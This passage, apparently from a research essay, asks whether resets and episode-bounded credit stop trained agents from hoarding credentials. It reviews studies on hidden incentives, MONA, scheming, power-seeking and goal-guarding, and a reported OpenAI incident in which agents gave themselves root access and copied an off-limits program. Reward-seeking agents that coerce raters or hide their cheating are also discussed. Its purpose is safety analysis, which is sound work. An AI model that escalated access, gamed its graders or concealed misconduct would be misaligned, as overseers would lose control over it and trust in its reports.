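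They compared this method, LaMer, with several ordinary reinforcement learning methods on a model with about 4 billion parameters. The table shows results for the best ordinary method.

| Task | Success on first attempt: ordinary | Success on first attempt: LaMer | Success within three attempts: ordinary | Success within three attempts: LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (moving boxes) | 41.6% | 42.4% | 44.1% | 55.9% |
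| MineSweeper | 52.0% | 44.1% | 55.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 67.8% | 75.2% | 89.1% |

In two of the three tasks, agents trained with LaMer did worse at first than agents given ordinary training, and much better later. Acquisition requires this kind of trade, but these agents gained information about one puzzle rather than resources for other tasks. Unlike ordinary training, LaMer also gave agents both credit across episodes and practice in using notes from earlier attempts, so one can't tell how much of the improvement came from each.

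In the small model, an algorithm with a discount of 0.6 would still not learn to take the detour. The detour gives up 0.30 of reward, and the later gains would be worth only 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, even over an endless chain of episodes. Over three episodes, a detour in the first would be worthwhile only if it gave up less than 0.048. An algorithm can therefore count rewards from later episodes but discount them too heavily to learn an acquisition that gives up a lot of reward at first.

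*MAGE* (2026) builds on the same idea but rewards each attempt for its improvement over the previous one, so early losses count for less. With two episodes and rewards R₁ and R₂, an action in the first episode gets credit for R₁ + γ(R₂ − R₁), where γ is the discount between episodes. At γ = 1, R₁ cancels out and only the second episode counts. A detour that lowers the first reward by 0.30 and raises the second by 0.05 is worthwhile whenever γ exceeds 6/7. If the algorithm simply added up rewards, the same detour would never be worthwhile over two episodes. MAGE was not designed to study acquisition, but under its formula a reward for improvement can encourage an agent to sacrifice early performance.

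### Hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether changing only the learning algorithm can make a learner start giving up immediate reward for later reward. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can score better by predicting more accurately or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

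"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive for a behavior *present* if the behavior would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would learn the behavior more often than chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because the behavior is too hard to learn. A perfect reset removes the incentive to gather resources for later episodes, whatever algorithm the developer uses. Limiting credit to the current episode hides that incentive but leaves it present, so another algorithm may reveal it.

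Krueger and colleagues built two simple environments, which they call unit tests. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero at the next step. This high prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next step easier to predict. A learner fails the test if it makes the high prediction.

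The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the reward at the next step by 1, much like acquiring a resource that lasts for one task. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −1/2. The developers want a learner that ignores the future, so the agent passes the test by defecting. Its policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. It learns by REINFORCE, a simple algorithm related to GRPO, and its actions get no credit for rewards at later steps.

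Learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the top 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, learners often failed the tests, although the rewards were the same and each learner's own updates still gave no weight to future rewards.

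Population-based training evaluates learners on their last step before selection and copies the weights of those that do well. A learner that cooperated earlier starts that step with an advantage, so selection can reward earlier cooperation. But failures also occurred when the interval between selections was a single step, so a longer time span couldn't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is benefiting from it.

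They tested these explanations separately. To isolate the effect of a longer time span, they replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximized total reward over each interval. Cooperation appeared only for intervals longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, with no outer loop and no credit for later steps. If both previous actions were equally common, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that usually cooperates will mostly cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0, while an agent that usually defects will mostly defect after defecting, which earns −1/2.

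In 10 of 30 runs, the Q-learning agent learned to cooperate most of the time, at rates of around 80–90% in the runs shown in detail. Both value estimates stayed near −0.07, and the pattern persisted in much longer runs. However, this required an unusual start, in which the agent had an invented memory of defecting and receiving a reward of −1/2, and its first step followed cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. Q-learning can therefore reveal the incentive, but the result doesn't show that it usually will.

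### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which puts several learners in separate copies of an environment and moves each learner to the next copy after every step. A learner that invests in one copy benefits the competitor that arrives next, so selection no longer favors the investment. A login shared with the whole group has no advantage under GRPO for much the same reason.

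In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was population-based training with ten learners and an interval of one step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Every Q-learning run passed.

It didn't work in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Twenty recommenders learn to predict which article a user will choose. Population-based training made them accurate sooner, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted users' interests further. When recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly capable learners could exploit the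 incentive.

Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning in recommenders trained without population-based training. Krueger and colleagues think it suits this environment poorly because the audiences become less alike over time, so a recommender that works well for one may work badly for another. Fresh sandboxes built from the same image are more like the unit tests, while deployed agents with months of different customers' files are more like the audiences.

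The paper reports an early result on very small learners, some with only one adjustable number. It shows that an algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive without any change to rewards, but it does not show how often this happens when developers train language-model agents.

### The episode that training optimizes

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether advanced AI might fake good behavior to gain power, Carlsmith (2023) uses these experiments to distinguish two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-looking unit after which developers give reward, such as a game of chess or one attempt at a coding task. The *incentivized episode* is the stretch of time over which training directly pressures the model to care about the consequences of an action. It can't be longer than the training run, because consequences after the run ends can't affect the weights. But it may be longer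 than the intuitive episode, so Carlsmith warns that developers can't assume the two match.

His example is an agent that each day either defects, taking 1 unit of reward for itself, or cooperates, giving 10 to the next day's agent. He expects it to learn to defect under plain policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and GRPO. Defecting earns the agent 11 instead of 10 on a day after cooperation, and 1 instead of 0 on a day after defection. The algorithm reinforces defecting for that extra 1, but it doesn't reinforce the previous day's cooperation for the 10 it provided.

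Carlsmith admits to some confusion about whether good days could reinforce cooperation. If the agent can't tell which kind of day it is having, a good day brings more reward than expected even if it cooperates. With plain policy gradients, the effect of this luck should average out. Suppose the agent cooperates 80% of the time. A lucky start then strengthens cooperation four times as often as defection, but each push towards cooperation is a quarter as strong, because the agent already cooperates most of the time. These pushes cancel, leaving only the 1-unit advantage of defecting. Q-learning doesn't cancel luck this way, because its average for each action reflects the circumstances in which the agent happened to take it.

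GRPO should behave much like REINFORCE here. If every attempt in a group starts with the same leftovers, their value cancels out directly. If the leftovers differ, the differences add noise but don't consistently push the agent towards leaving more. The cancellation is only approximate in real systems, which may train on attempts that began under an older version of the model. This could distort what the agent learns, but there is no obvious reason it would favor acquisition.

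### Evidence from language models

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, varied the credit span on language models while keeping the rewards the same. Their tasks have two steps within one episode, and what the model does in the first step persists and affects its reward in the second. This structure is similar to that of the experiments on hidden incentives, though the study did not replicate them.

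In one task, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The tests are rewarded for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the test-writing step also gets credit when the code passes. The model learned to write correct but very easy tests, followed by poor code that passed them. When each step got credit only for its own reward, the model scored lower on its own tests but higher on separate, high-quality ones. This strategy of writing easy tests appeared during training under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

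In another task, the model rewrites a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan based on the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With the shorter credit span, nationality had no effect on the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

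The trick returned when they had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result to score the summary. The algorithm still gave each step credit only for its own reward, but the summary's reward now depended on the decision that followed. A developer could do the same by accident with persistent memory, for example by rewarding an agent for useful notes and measuring usefulness by how well a later session performs with them. A stolen password in the notes could then earn reward immediately, even though credit officially stops at the end of the episode.

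These experiments give good evidence that the credit span matters for language models as well as tiny learners. Their main limitations are that the language-model episodes had only two steps and that, in the coding task, the researchers told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. Farquhar and colleagues also note that short-sighted training removes an incentive for the behavior but doesn't guarantee that the behavior won't occur, because it could come from elsewhere in the model's training.

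Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, found a case where behavior that benefits later episodes persisted even when the learning algorithm gave no credit for those benefits. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to choose between three slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. The machines stayed the same for 30 episodes on average, and the model could see a record of earlier choices. It scored 0.704 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect knowledge. The score fell to 0.043 when the machines changed after every episode, and to −0.052 when the model could see only a very short record. Removing credit for rewards in later episodes made no appreciable difference to the score.

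They suggest that the model's estimates vary when it has little evidence, so it tries different machines and settles on one as evidence accumulates. The model would then explore without having learned that exploration leads to later reward. Confining credit to the episode therefore does not always prevent behavior with later benefits, although removing credit across episodes did reduce the score from 0.670 to 0.408 in a harder task, where the model had to find its way across a grid. Varying estimates can explain why a model would try several slot machines, but they are a weaker explanation for why it would give up reward to obtain and store a password.

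### Outer loops in current practice

Carlsmith illustrates population-based training with developers who let 1,000 agents play 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the final game. Any agent that sacrificed earlier games to improve its last one would have an advantage. Choosing between models when training current agents could have the same effect only if the score includes benefits from earlier episodes and those benefits stay with the model that produced them.

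Checkpoint selection could register payoffs from later episodes. Developers can save copies of a model during training, test them and continue with the best. If every test starts in a clean environment, as Anthropic recommends for evaluations, resources from earlier episodes can't affect the choice. But if each checkpoint runs for several weeks with its own memory store and the developers compare total performance, a checkpoint that gathers useful credentials could win even if no reward in its training favored gathering them. This selection is probably weak, since choosing one of 16 checkpoints once provides far less pressure than repeatedly replacing a fifth of a population. It also can't favor acquiring resources unless the checkpoints differ in their tendency to do so.

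Changes that developers make to training environments could matter more. A team might notice that agents with lasting notes do better on long projects, and respond by training on longer chains of tasks or rewarding useful notes. This would extend the credit span, so later updates could directly reinforce acquisition. Training a model to imitate successful customer histories could have a similar effect. If developers selected whole histories by their final results, the model would imitate early acquisitions along with the later work that benefited from them. Selecting each session by its own result would give early acquisitions no credit for that later work.

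Carlsmith considers researchers' choices among learning algorithms a possible outer loop, but thinks their influence is generally weak enough to ignore compared with gradient descent, which adjusts the weights. That seems reasonable for occasional choices between finished models. It is less reassuring when the choice changes the rewards or the credit span, because gradient descent then produces most of the choice's effect on the model.

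Developers could try to adapt context swapping to checkpoint selection by giving each checkpoint a memory store that another one had built, so that no checkpoint would benefit from its own. But the stores might fit different tasks, as the simulated audiences did, and a checkpoint might do badly simply because it couldn't use another's notes. Testing all checkpoints from the same clean state would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't measure how well they use memory that they built themselves.

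## What agents trained with resets do when state persists

Most coding agents train in environments that reset, with credit that stops at the end of each episode. Suppose a company gives such an agent a long-running job and a persistent memory folder. During the job, the agent sees a key to the company's cloud account that it doesn't need. No reward in training depended on saving a key for a later task, and people could cite that fact to argue either that the agent will leave the key alone or that it will save it.

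### Why resets might protect

Under a perfect reset, an agent gets no reward from storing resources for later episodes, and training makes it less likely to take detours that gather resources but reduce its reward. After thousands of tasks, the agent should go straight to work. Persistent storage in deployment doesn't change the agent's weights, so it keeps the same habits. To start hoarding, it would have to do something that training never rewarded.

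This protection is weakest for quick acquisitions, such as copying a password that is already on the screen, because training does little to discourage them. A model may already tend to keep passwords because it imitates the human-written text it learned from.

### Why resets might only hide the payoff

Every training episode ended in a wipe, so the agent would have behaved the same way and earned the same rewards whether it learned "don't spend time gathering things for later" or "don't spend time gathering things that will be wiped". In a job with lasting storage, an agent that learned the first rule still ignores the key, while an agent that learned the second no longer has a reason to ignore it.

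The agent can apply the conditional rule only if it knows that state persists, which it usually will. An operator who attaches a memory folder normally tells the agent about it, since the folder is useless otherwise. The agent might also notice files from last week.

A developer could instead train an agent in environments where state persists and penalize needless copies. The agent would then learn not to keep a password even when keeping it would work, which training with resets never teaches.

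It's hard to predict which rule an agent will learn. The unconditional rule is simpler, and an agent that has never seen state survive has had no practice telling the two cases apart. But a language model starts reinforcement learning with a good idea of what passwords and hard disks are. It could work out, without training in either setting, that saving a key is pointless in a temporary sandbox and useful on a permanent server. What an agent does therefore depends largely on how much it acts from habit and how much it reasons about its situation.

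### Three routes to acquisition

An agent might save the key out of *reinforced habit*, because saving things for later episodes earned reward in training. A perfect reset prevents this habit from forming. Assigning credit only within each episode mostly prevents it too, even if some state carries over, though outer loops and unusual algorithms create exceptions.

The agent might also save the key by *planning on the spot*. It reads that its folder will last, infers that the key would make later jobs easier, and copies it. This doesn't require past reward for saving keys. Resets make such a plan pointless during training, but the agent can still make it when state persists.

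The remaining route is *generalization from acquisition within an episode*. An agent may learn in training to look for extra access because it helps finish the current task, then do the same in deployment, where the access persists after the task ends. Resets don't prevent this, because the agent is rewarded before the environment resets.

An agent that generalizes its training habits to deployment can accumulate resources without planning to hoard them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in one task out of ten an agent picks up a useful login for that task, and a copy happens to stay in its working notes. With perfect resets, it never holds more than it found in the current task. If each login instead has a 0.95 probability of surviving each task boundary, the agent holds 1.8 logins on average after 50 tasks, and with a probability of 0.99 it holds about 4. The agent would accumulate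 these logins in deployment even though its weights and habits were the same as in training, where it looked harmless.

### A test of habits in a new setting

*Agents Learn Their Runtime* (May, Salgarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents carry habits about state from training into a setting where state behaves differently. The resets in this study happen within an episode rather than between episodes. The agent solves a puzzle by writing short Python programs, one per turn. In the persistent setting, variables created by one program remain available to the next. In the stateless setting, the interpreter (the software that runs the code) clears them after every turn, but the agent can still read everything its programs have printed.

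Each puzzle has 40 to 65 items with hidden weights, values and classes. The agent inspects items and takes some of them, up to a weight limit. Only four of 26 classes are allowed, and the agent finds out which by trying to take items. Its score is the value it collects divided by the best possible value.

Gemini 3 Flash worked through the same puzzles in both the persistent and stateless settings, and May and colleagues kept 1,000 puzzles for which both transcripts were good enough. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model, to imitate the persistent transcripts and another to imitate the stateless ones. They then ran both copies in both settings on 25 new puzzles, with a limit of either 80 or 25 tool calls per turn.

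| Variables in training | Variables in the test | Score at 80 calls | Tokens at 80 calls | Score at 25 calls | Tokens at 25 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 0.77 | 37,000 | 0.66 | 113,000 |
| Kept | Cleared | 0.61 | 162,000 | 0.07 | 498,000 |
| Cleared | Kept | 0.23 | 128,000 | 0.12 | 288,000 |
| Cleared | Cleared | 0.51 | 146,000 | 0.26 | 172,000 |

The agent that trained with lasting variables did much worse when it lost them. At 80 calls it scored 0.61 instead of 0.77 and used 4.4 times as many tokens. At 25 calls it scored 0.07 instead of 0.66. It kept referring to variables that no longer existed, and when the call limit cut its work short, it usually started again from the beginning. It made 681 inspections per puzzle but saw only about 26 different items. Those items were enough to build a solution worth 0.71 of the optimum, but the agent almost never did so.

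The reverse case, in which an agent trained with cleared variables and then got to keep them, is closer to training with resets and then getting lasting storage. The agent's score fell from 0.51 to 0.23 at 80 calls and from 0.26 to 0.12 at 25. It seems to have kept working the way it had learned, even though its instructions included examples of reuse and stated that variables would last and that it should never paste code again.

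The first version of the paper reports a more direct test on 100 hard puzzles. The agent trained with cleared variables reloaded its software libraries at every step and never reused a variable over a longer stretch of turns, even when all of them were available. It used about 55,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with 19,000 for the agent trained with lasting variables. However, it scored 72.5% of the optimum with lasting variables and 67.7% without them. May and colleagues concluded that a mismatch changes how agents reach solutions but has no statistically significant effect on the quality of those solutions. The latest version drops that general claim because a mismatch can ruin the result when the call limit is tight.

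The evidence that lasting variables lower the reset-trained agent's scores is weaker than the evidence that they fail to help it. May and colleagues repeated the training twice more and compared all three runs on eight puzzles. At 80 calls, the agent scored lower with lasting variables than without them in every run (0.11 against 0.33, 0.14 against 0.34, and 0.19 against 0.37). At 25 calls, there was no consistent difference. They also tried two other tasks, finding a route through a hidden network and working out a hidden mathematical rule, with 16 instances of each. In the network task, agents trained with cleared variables scored 0.44 with lasting variables and 0.33 without at 80 calls, but 0.32 and 0.53 at 25 calls. With so few instances, these differences could easily be noise.

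The agent trained on stateless transcripts may also have had worse training data, which makes the two kinds of training harder to compare. Those transcripts were about 2.3 times as long as the persistent ones because they repeat so much information, and 117 of the 1,000 showed signs of having been cut to fit, compared with none of the persistent transcripts.

The experiment still gives the protective view some support. An agent can carry a habit from a setting without lasting state into one with it, and ignore a plain statement that things have changed. In a further test, May and colleagues put the agent trained with lasting variables in a setting that cleared variables except when the call limit interrupted it. This exception closed only 17% of the gap in scores. Listing the surviving variables for the agent cut its restarts from 86% to 31% of the turns after an interruption, but its score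 stayed at 0.08. The list conflicted with the statement elsewhere in the prompt that variables would be cleared. Even so, having state available and knowing about it wasn't enough for this model to use it well.

This may not apply well to acquiring resources. The models were small and learned by imitating transcripts rather than by reinforcement learning. The state consisted of interpreter variables that were part of the task, and the models had no credentials or spare machines to gather. A model that fails to reuse a list of puzzle items might still recognize that an administrator's password is worth keeping.

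However, the agents that trained with cleared variables learned to print their data, because the transcript survived when the variables didn't. The transcript was an approved place to keep information, and the agents used it within a single episode. A reset between episodes that clears the sandbox but misses a shared server also leaves an agent somewhere to keep information, but the agent would learn to use the server for later episodes only if it received credit for doing so.

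### Planning with state that lasts

More capable agents seem to benefit readily from persistent state. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares five agents on a series of research tasks, with persistent state and with resets. On average, all five made faster progress within a fixed budget when state persisted, mainly because they reached a first valid solution sooner. In the synthetic part of the series, the advantage in finding better solutions grew on later tasks, which suggests that useful experience can accumulate.

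However, lasting state mostly gave the agents a head start and didn't consistently improve their final results. After adjusting for the number of solutions tried and the time before the first valid one, only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet kept a clear advantage. After also subtracting the quality of the first solution, no model did. A saved credential would also give an agent a head start, so this is roughly the kind of benefit that matters for acquisition. But developers may have trained some of these models to use memory, so the result can't show that planning alone was enough.

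An agent that plans also has to judge what is worth keeping. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on long data-analysis tasks, in which they increasingly rely on variables and code they set up earlier. In one experiment, it wiped the code environment once, partway through each task. Accuracy afterwards rose on tasks where the agent had done badly without a wipe, and fell where it had done well. Some of that would happen by chance, because tasks picked for a low score tend to score higher on a second run. Still, an agent can plausibly be better off without its own earlier mistakes. In the small model, the gain g from keeping something would then be negative.

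Unlike notes and variables, credentials add to what an agent is allowed or able to do. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, treats "authority persistence" as a separate category, in which an agent keeps credentials or permissions after the interaction that provided them. The survey finds much stronger public evidence for agents completing bounded episodes than for agents managing obligations over weeks or months. Little is therefore known about how well agents would plan around a stock of credentials over such long periods.

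None of these works measures whether agents gather more when their gains last, and no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do so for language-model agents. A simple experiment could give an agent the same tasks under two sets of instructions, one saying that its files will be wiped and the other that they will last. Experimenters would leave an unneeded credential in plain view and count how often the agent copies it. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without resets would help separate planning from habit. Until someone does this, the case for planning rests on what agents can evidently reason about, and we don't know how often they would act on it.

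### Goals that fit the training rewards

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a more formal version of the worry that resets leave some situations untested. Krakovna and Kramar ask what follows if an agent learns a goal in training and we know only that the goal fits its training behavior. They call the set of all such goals the *training-compatible goal set*. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behavior. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

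Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a situation it never saw in training, where it can shut down or carry on. They assume that it can't return from there to any state it saw in training, that no state has a negative reward, and that the agent gives enough weight to later rewards.

Suppose that shutting down is the best choice under some goal. Let r be the reward for the shutdown state, which the agent receives once, and q the reward for another state that it can reach and revisit. Later visits count for less, so together the visits are worth V immediate ones, or qV. Shutdown can be best only if r is at least qV, so when V is greater than 1, r must be larger than q. If the two rewards are swapped, revisiting is worth rV and shutting down only q, so the agent should carry on.

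With a discount rate of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever has a V of 10 if it is one step away, and V stays above 1 up to 22 steps away. If n states qualify, every goal that favors shutdown has n swapped versions that favor carrying on. The swaps change rewards only for states the agent never visited in training, so the new goals fit the training record as well as the old one. Therefore, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is at least three quarters if three states qualify.

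The proof concerns shutdown, but part of it applies to resets. Under a perfect reset, the agent never begins a task with last week's key in its folder, so no training reward depends on how it values that situation. The set of goals consistent with training therefore still includes some that make the key worth having and others that make it worthless. This is the earlier argument about conditional and unconditional rules, applied to goals. The fraction n/(n + 1) doesn't automatically carry over, because saving a key is a different choice from staying switched on.

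Thorstad includes this result among the theorems he examines, and it addresses part of his objection to counting shuffled goals, since it counts only the goals that training leaves open. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random from those goals, and this is the weakest part of the argument. In their formalism, the reward for a state that training never visited is independent of the reward for a nearly identical state that it did visit, whereas real networks tend to treat similar situations similarly. A goal drawn at random from the CoinRun set could reward any spot in the unfamiliar levels, so most draws wouldn't send the agent to the end of the level. The actual agent reliably went there because the reward had always been at the end of the level during training.

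An agent drawn to whatever used to go with reward may well be better able to get it if it stays active and has more resources, so the details of its goal might not matter much. But this argument assumes that the agent sees the connection and acts on it, which can't be shown by counting the goals that staying active and having resources would serve.

The result applies even less well to language models. They enter reinforcement learning with dispositions learned from an enormous amount of human text, and developers often penalize them for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. It isn't clear that they learn anything like a single goal, or that they behave optimally even on their training tasks. Krakovna and Kramar acknowledge that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward, and they would like others to investigate whether it learns a goal at all. Their result shows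 that rewards from training with resets are compatible with goals that favor keeping things, but it gives little reason to think that a language model has such a goal.

### Acquisition that earned reward at OpenAI

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) provides direct evidence that acquisition within an episode can earn reward. It describes a training task in which an agent had to publish a post on a local copy of a social media site and make the post show a particular time. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment widely, gave itself root access (full administrative control of a machine), and used it to change the time. It received a positive reward.

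In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the library and look at the outputs. The agent found a flaw in the setup that gave it access to the original program, and it copied that program into its submission. Training rewarded and reinforced the copying too.

Neither agent needed its new access to last beyond the episode. A perfect reset would have removed the root access afterwards but would not have changed what the agent learned.

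Broken tasks are probably especially effective at teaching agents to break the rules. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks but acknowledges that it's difficult to ensure every problem has an intended solution in training runs of this size. The report doesn't describe the learning algorithm, but if it resembles GRPO, the model would learn nothing from eight failed attempts at a task that can't be solved within the rules. If one of the eight broke the rules and passed, training would strongly reinforce what it did. Such a task can't reward staying within the rules unless the grader also checks how the agent got its result.

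OpenAI reviewed records of the models' reasoning to see how common this behavior had been. What it calls out-of-bounds infrastructure probing became more common over part of one training run behind the model that did most of the damage in the July break-ins. Probing was particularly common when tools or internet access the agents expected were missing or faulty.

We would expect this trend if rewards were strengthening out-of-bounds behavior, but the trend alone doesn't prove that they were. The model was also becoming more capable during the run, and a more capable model would find more openings even if it were no more inclined to look for them. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of the run without those rewards, but it reports no such test. It also did the review itself, with hindsight about what to look for. Still, the two examples show that training rewarded out-of-bounds behavior,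 and reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that is rewarded.

If the inclination carries over into deployment, its effects can outlast the task. An agent that gives itself root access to get around a missing permission loses it within the hour in a sandbox, when the sandbox resets, but may still have it the following month on a customer's server. This can happen even if the agent took the access only for the task at hand and kept no record of it, though a note in its memory would make the access easier to use again.

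The inclination may be weaker in deployment. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises off-limits infrastructure during a cybersecurity evaluation. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI's customers get. This model's behavior depended heavily on its surroundings, unlike that of the small Qwen agents, which had ignored an explicit statement about theirs. This sensitivity is reassuring where the instructions tell an agent to stay within its permissions, and it makes it more likely that such a model would respond to being told that its files will last.

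## Whether resets favour goals confined to the episode

How an agent uses persistent storage depends partly on how far ahead its goals extend. An agent that cares about later tasks has a use for a key it could save for next week, but one that cares only about its present task does not, even if it knows that its folder will last. Resets could influence these goals as well as the agent's habits.

Much of the debate concerns *reward seeking*, in which an agent pursues reward for its own sake and treats the task as a means of getting it. A reward-seeking coding agent would fix a bug if that were the easiest way to pass the tests, and tamper with the tests if that were easier. An *on-episode* reward seeker cares only about reward in the present episode, while a *beyond-episode* reward seeker also cares about reward in other episodes, perhaps in every run of the same model. In the small model,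 the on-episode seeker makes the detour only if the login gains it more reward than the detour loses before the task ends. The beyond-episode seeker also counts the gains in later tasks.

Carlsmith considers on-episode seekers much less dangerous than agents with long-term goals. If no AI could take power from humans for at least six months, an on-episode seeker with shorter episodes would gain nothing by helping to prepare a takeover, and would reveal another AI's plans if that earned it reward. Developers could also catch it more easily, by truthfully offering it reward for misbehaving and seeing whether it accepts. An agent with longer-term goals might refuse because it expects to get more later by looking trustworthy now.

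An agent that cares only about the current episode can still be unsafe. In an objection to the report, one reader described an agent that can force its human raters to give it top marks. It refuses to do this in a training simulation, because the people who actually score it are outside the simulation and would mark it down. In deployment it can reach the real raters, so the same reasoning leads it to force them, even though it has no interest in later episodes. Carlsmith accepts that an on-episode seeker would take control of its reward if it could, but a short episode gives it less time to do so.

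### Why goals might outlast the episode

A time limit on an agent's work doesn't necessarily limit what the agent cares about. If training allows five minutes for each math problem, the agent may come to care about solving the problem, no matter how long it takes. Carlsmith suggests that goals may have no time limit by default. If so, developers would have to do extra work to make an agent indifferent to everything after a certain point, and they may not know how.

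A goal that extends beyond the episode can also earn the same reward as one confined to it. Suppose an agent gets reward for collecting gold coins. It behaves the same way whether it wants coins in this episode or coins over all time, as long as it doesn't know that other episodes exist or rarely has a chance to give up coins now for more later.

Agents may also measure time differently from people. An agent that always had 100 clicks per task in training might learn to finish within 100 clicks. Those clicks might take a few minutes in a sandbox but weeks in a job that involves waiting for a customer's replies. Carlsmith thinks uncertainty about how agents measure time makes longer goals more likely, because an episode ends at a point in calendar time, which a limit in clicks may not match.

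Some researchers expect an agent to develop longer-term goals when it reflects on what it wants. An agent might begin with a jumble of impulses that favor coins, try to make sense of them, and decide that it wants as many coins as possible over all time. Carlsmith is skeptical, because plenty of people think hard about their goals and still choose short-term ones. He also worries that AI safety researchers who care about the very long term too readily assume that any rational agent would care about it too.

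Training might also lengthen the time horizon of an agent's goals because doing so improves its performance. An agent that wants something in the distant future, and understands how training works, may try hard to earn reward so that training doesn't change what it wants. Researchers call this *goal-guarding*. But gradient descent adjusts the weights in tiny steps, each of which has to increase reward, and looking a few minutes further ahead gives an agent little reason to guard its goals. Carlsmith compares the process to making slight changes to the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family until he cares about the distant future. He doesn't rule out that training could do this, since people have poor intuitions about what many small steps can achieve.

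The main argument on the other side is that training doesn't reward an agent for what happens after the episode, and lowers its score whenever it gives up present reward for something later. If the math agent spends its five minutes writing a letter that urges the world to solve the problem within a century, it fails the task. Developers can strengthen this pressure by offering the agent fewer coins now for more later, and penalizing it if it accepts. This works best before the agent understands that it is in training. After that, an agent that wants coins over all time might refuse the offer to keep training from changing its goal.

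A perfect reset weakens this argument because it removes most of the trades. Nothing the agent does today affects next week's coins, so wanting next week's coins rarely lowers its score. To penalize such trades, developers would have to let something persist between episodes, or convince the agent that something does.

Resets also have no effect on goals that developers instill deliberately. A company that wants an agent to maximize next year's profit can't wait a year to score each attempt, so it may reward actions that it predicts will be profitable. If this works, the agent cares about results that never influenced its reward. Ordinary safety training does this to a small degree, since developers want a model to refuse to help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade. Carlsmith also suspects that longer episodes make goals with longer time horizons more likely, because they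 give an agent more practice in thinking about distant consequences, but he describes part of this as a hazy intuition.

### What changes when episodes interact

Two researchers applied this kind of reasoning to reward seekers in a 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum. They think a model may begin reinforcement learning with an interest in more than its own episode. Its training text usually uses a model's name for all of that model's runs, as if they were one individual, and developers train the model to have the same character in every run. If the model takes "I" to mean its weights, getting reward for itself includes getting it in other episodes.

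Training may be able to change what a model identifies with. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on five conceptions of themselves (as their weights, a single instance, a whole model family, a goal or a preference) and examines whether this changes their behavior. A selfish agent would have reason to acquire a key that only a later instance could use if it identified with its weights, but not if it identified with one instance.

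In isolated episodes, a beyond-episode seeker has little opportunity to act on its wider interest, so the interest barely reduces its reward and can survive training. When episodes interact, the interest can reduce its reward more. One example, from LessWrong, is *confessions*, a method in which a model finishes a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated. An on-episode seeker reports the cheating, because only the confession affects its present reward. A beyond-episode seeker may hide the cheating to keep developers from closing the loophole it used, and so get a lower reward.

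Coding could create similar conflicts. Several runs of a model might work on the same codebase, each with its own subtask and reward. A beyond-episode seeker would stop to help the others and do worse on its own subtask. It might also try to leave clues for future episodes or influence the program that will grade those episodes. Such attempts use up turns, and a monitor might catch them, so they lower the agent's present reward even if later runs benefit.

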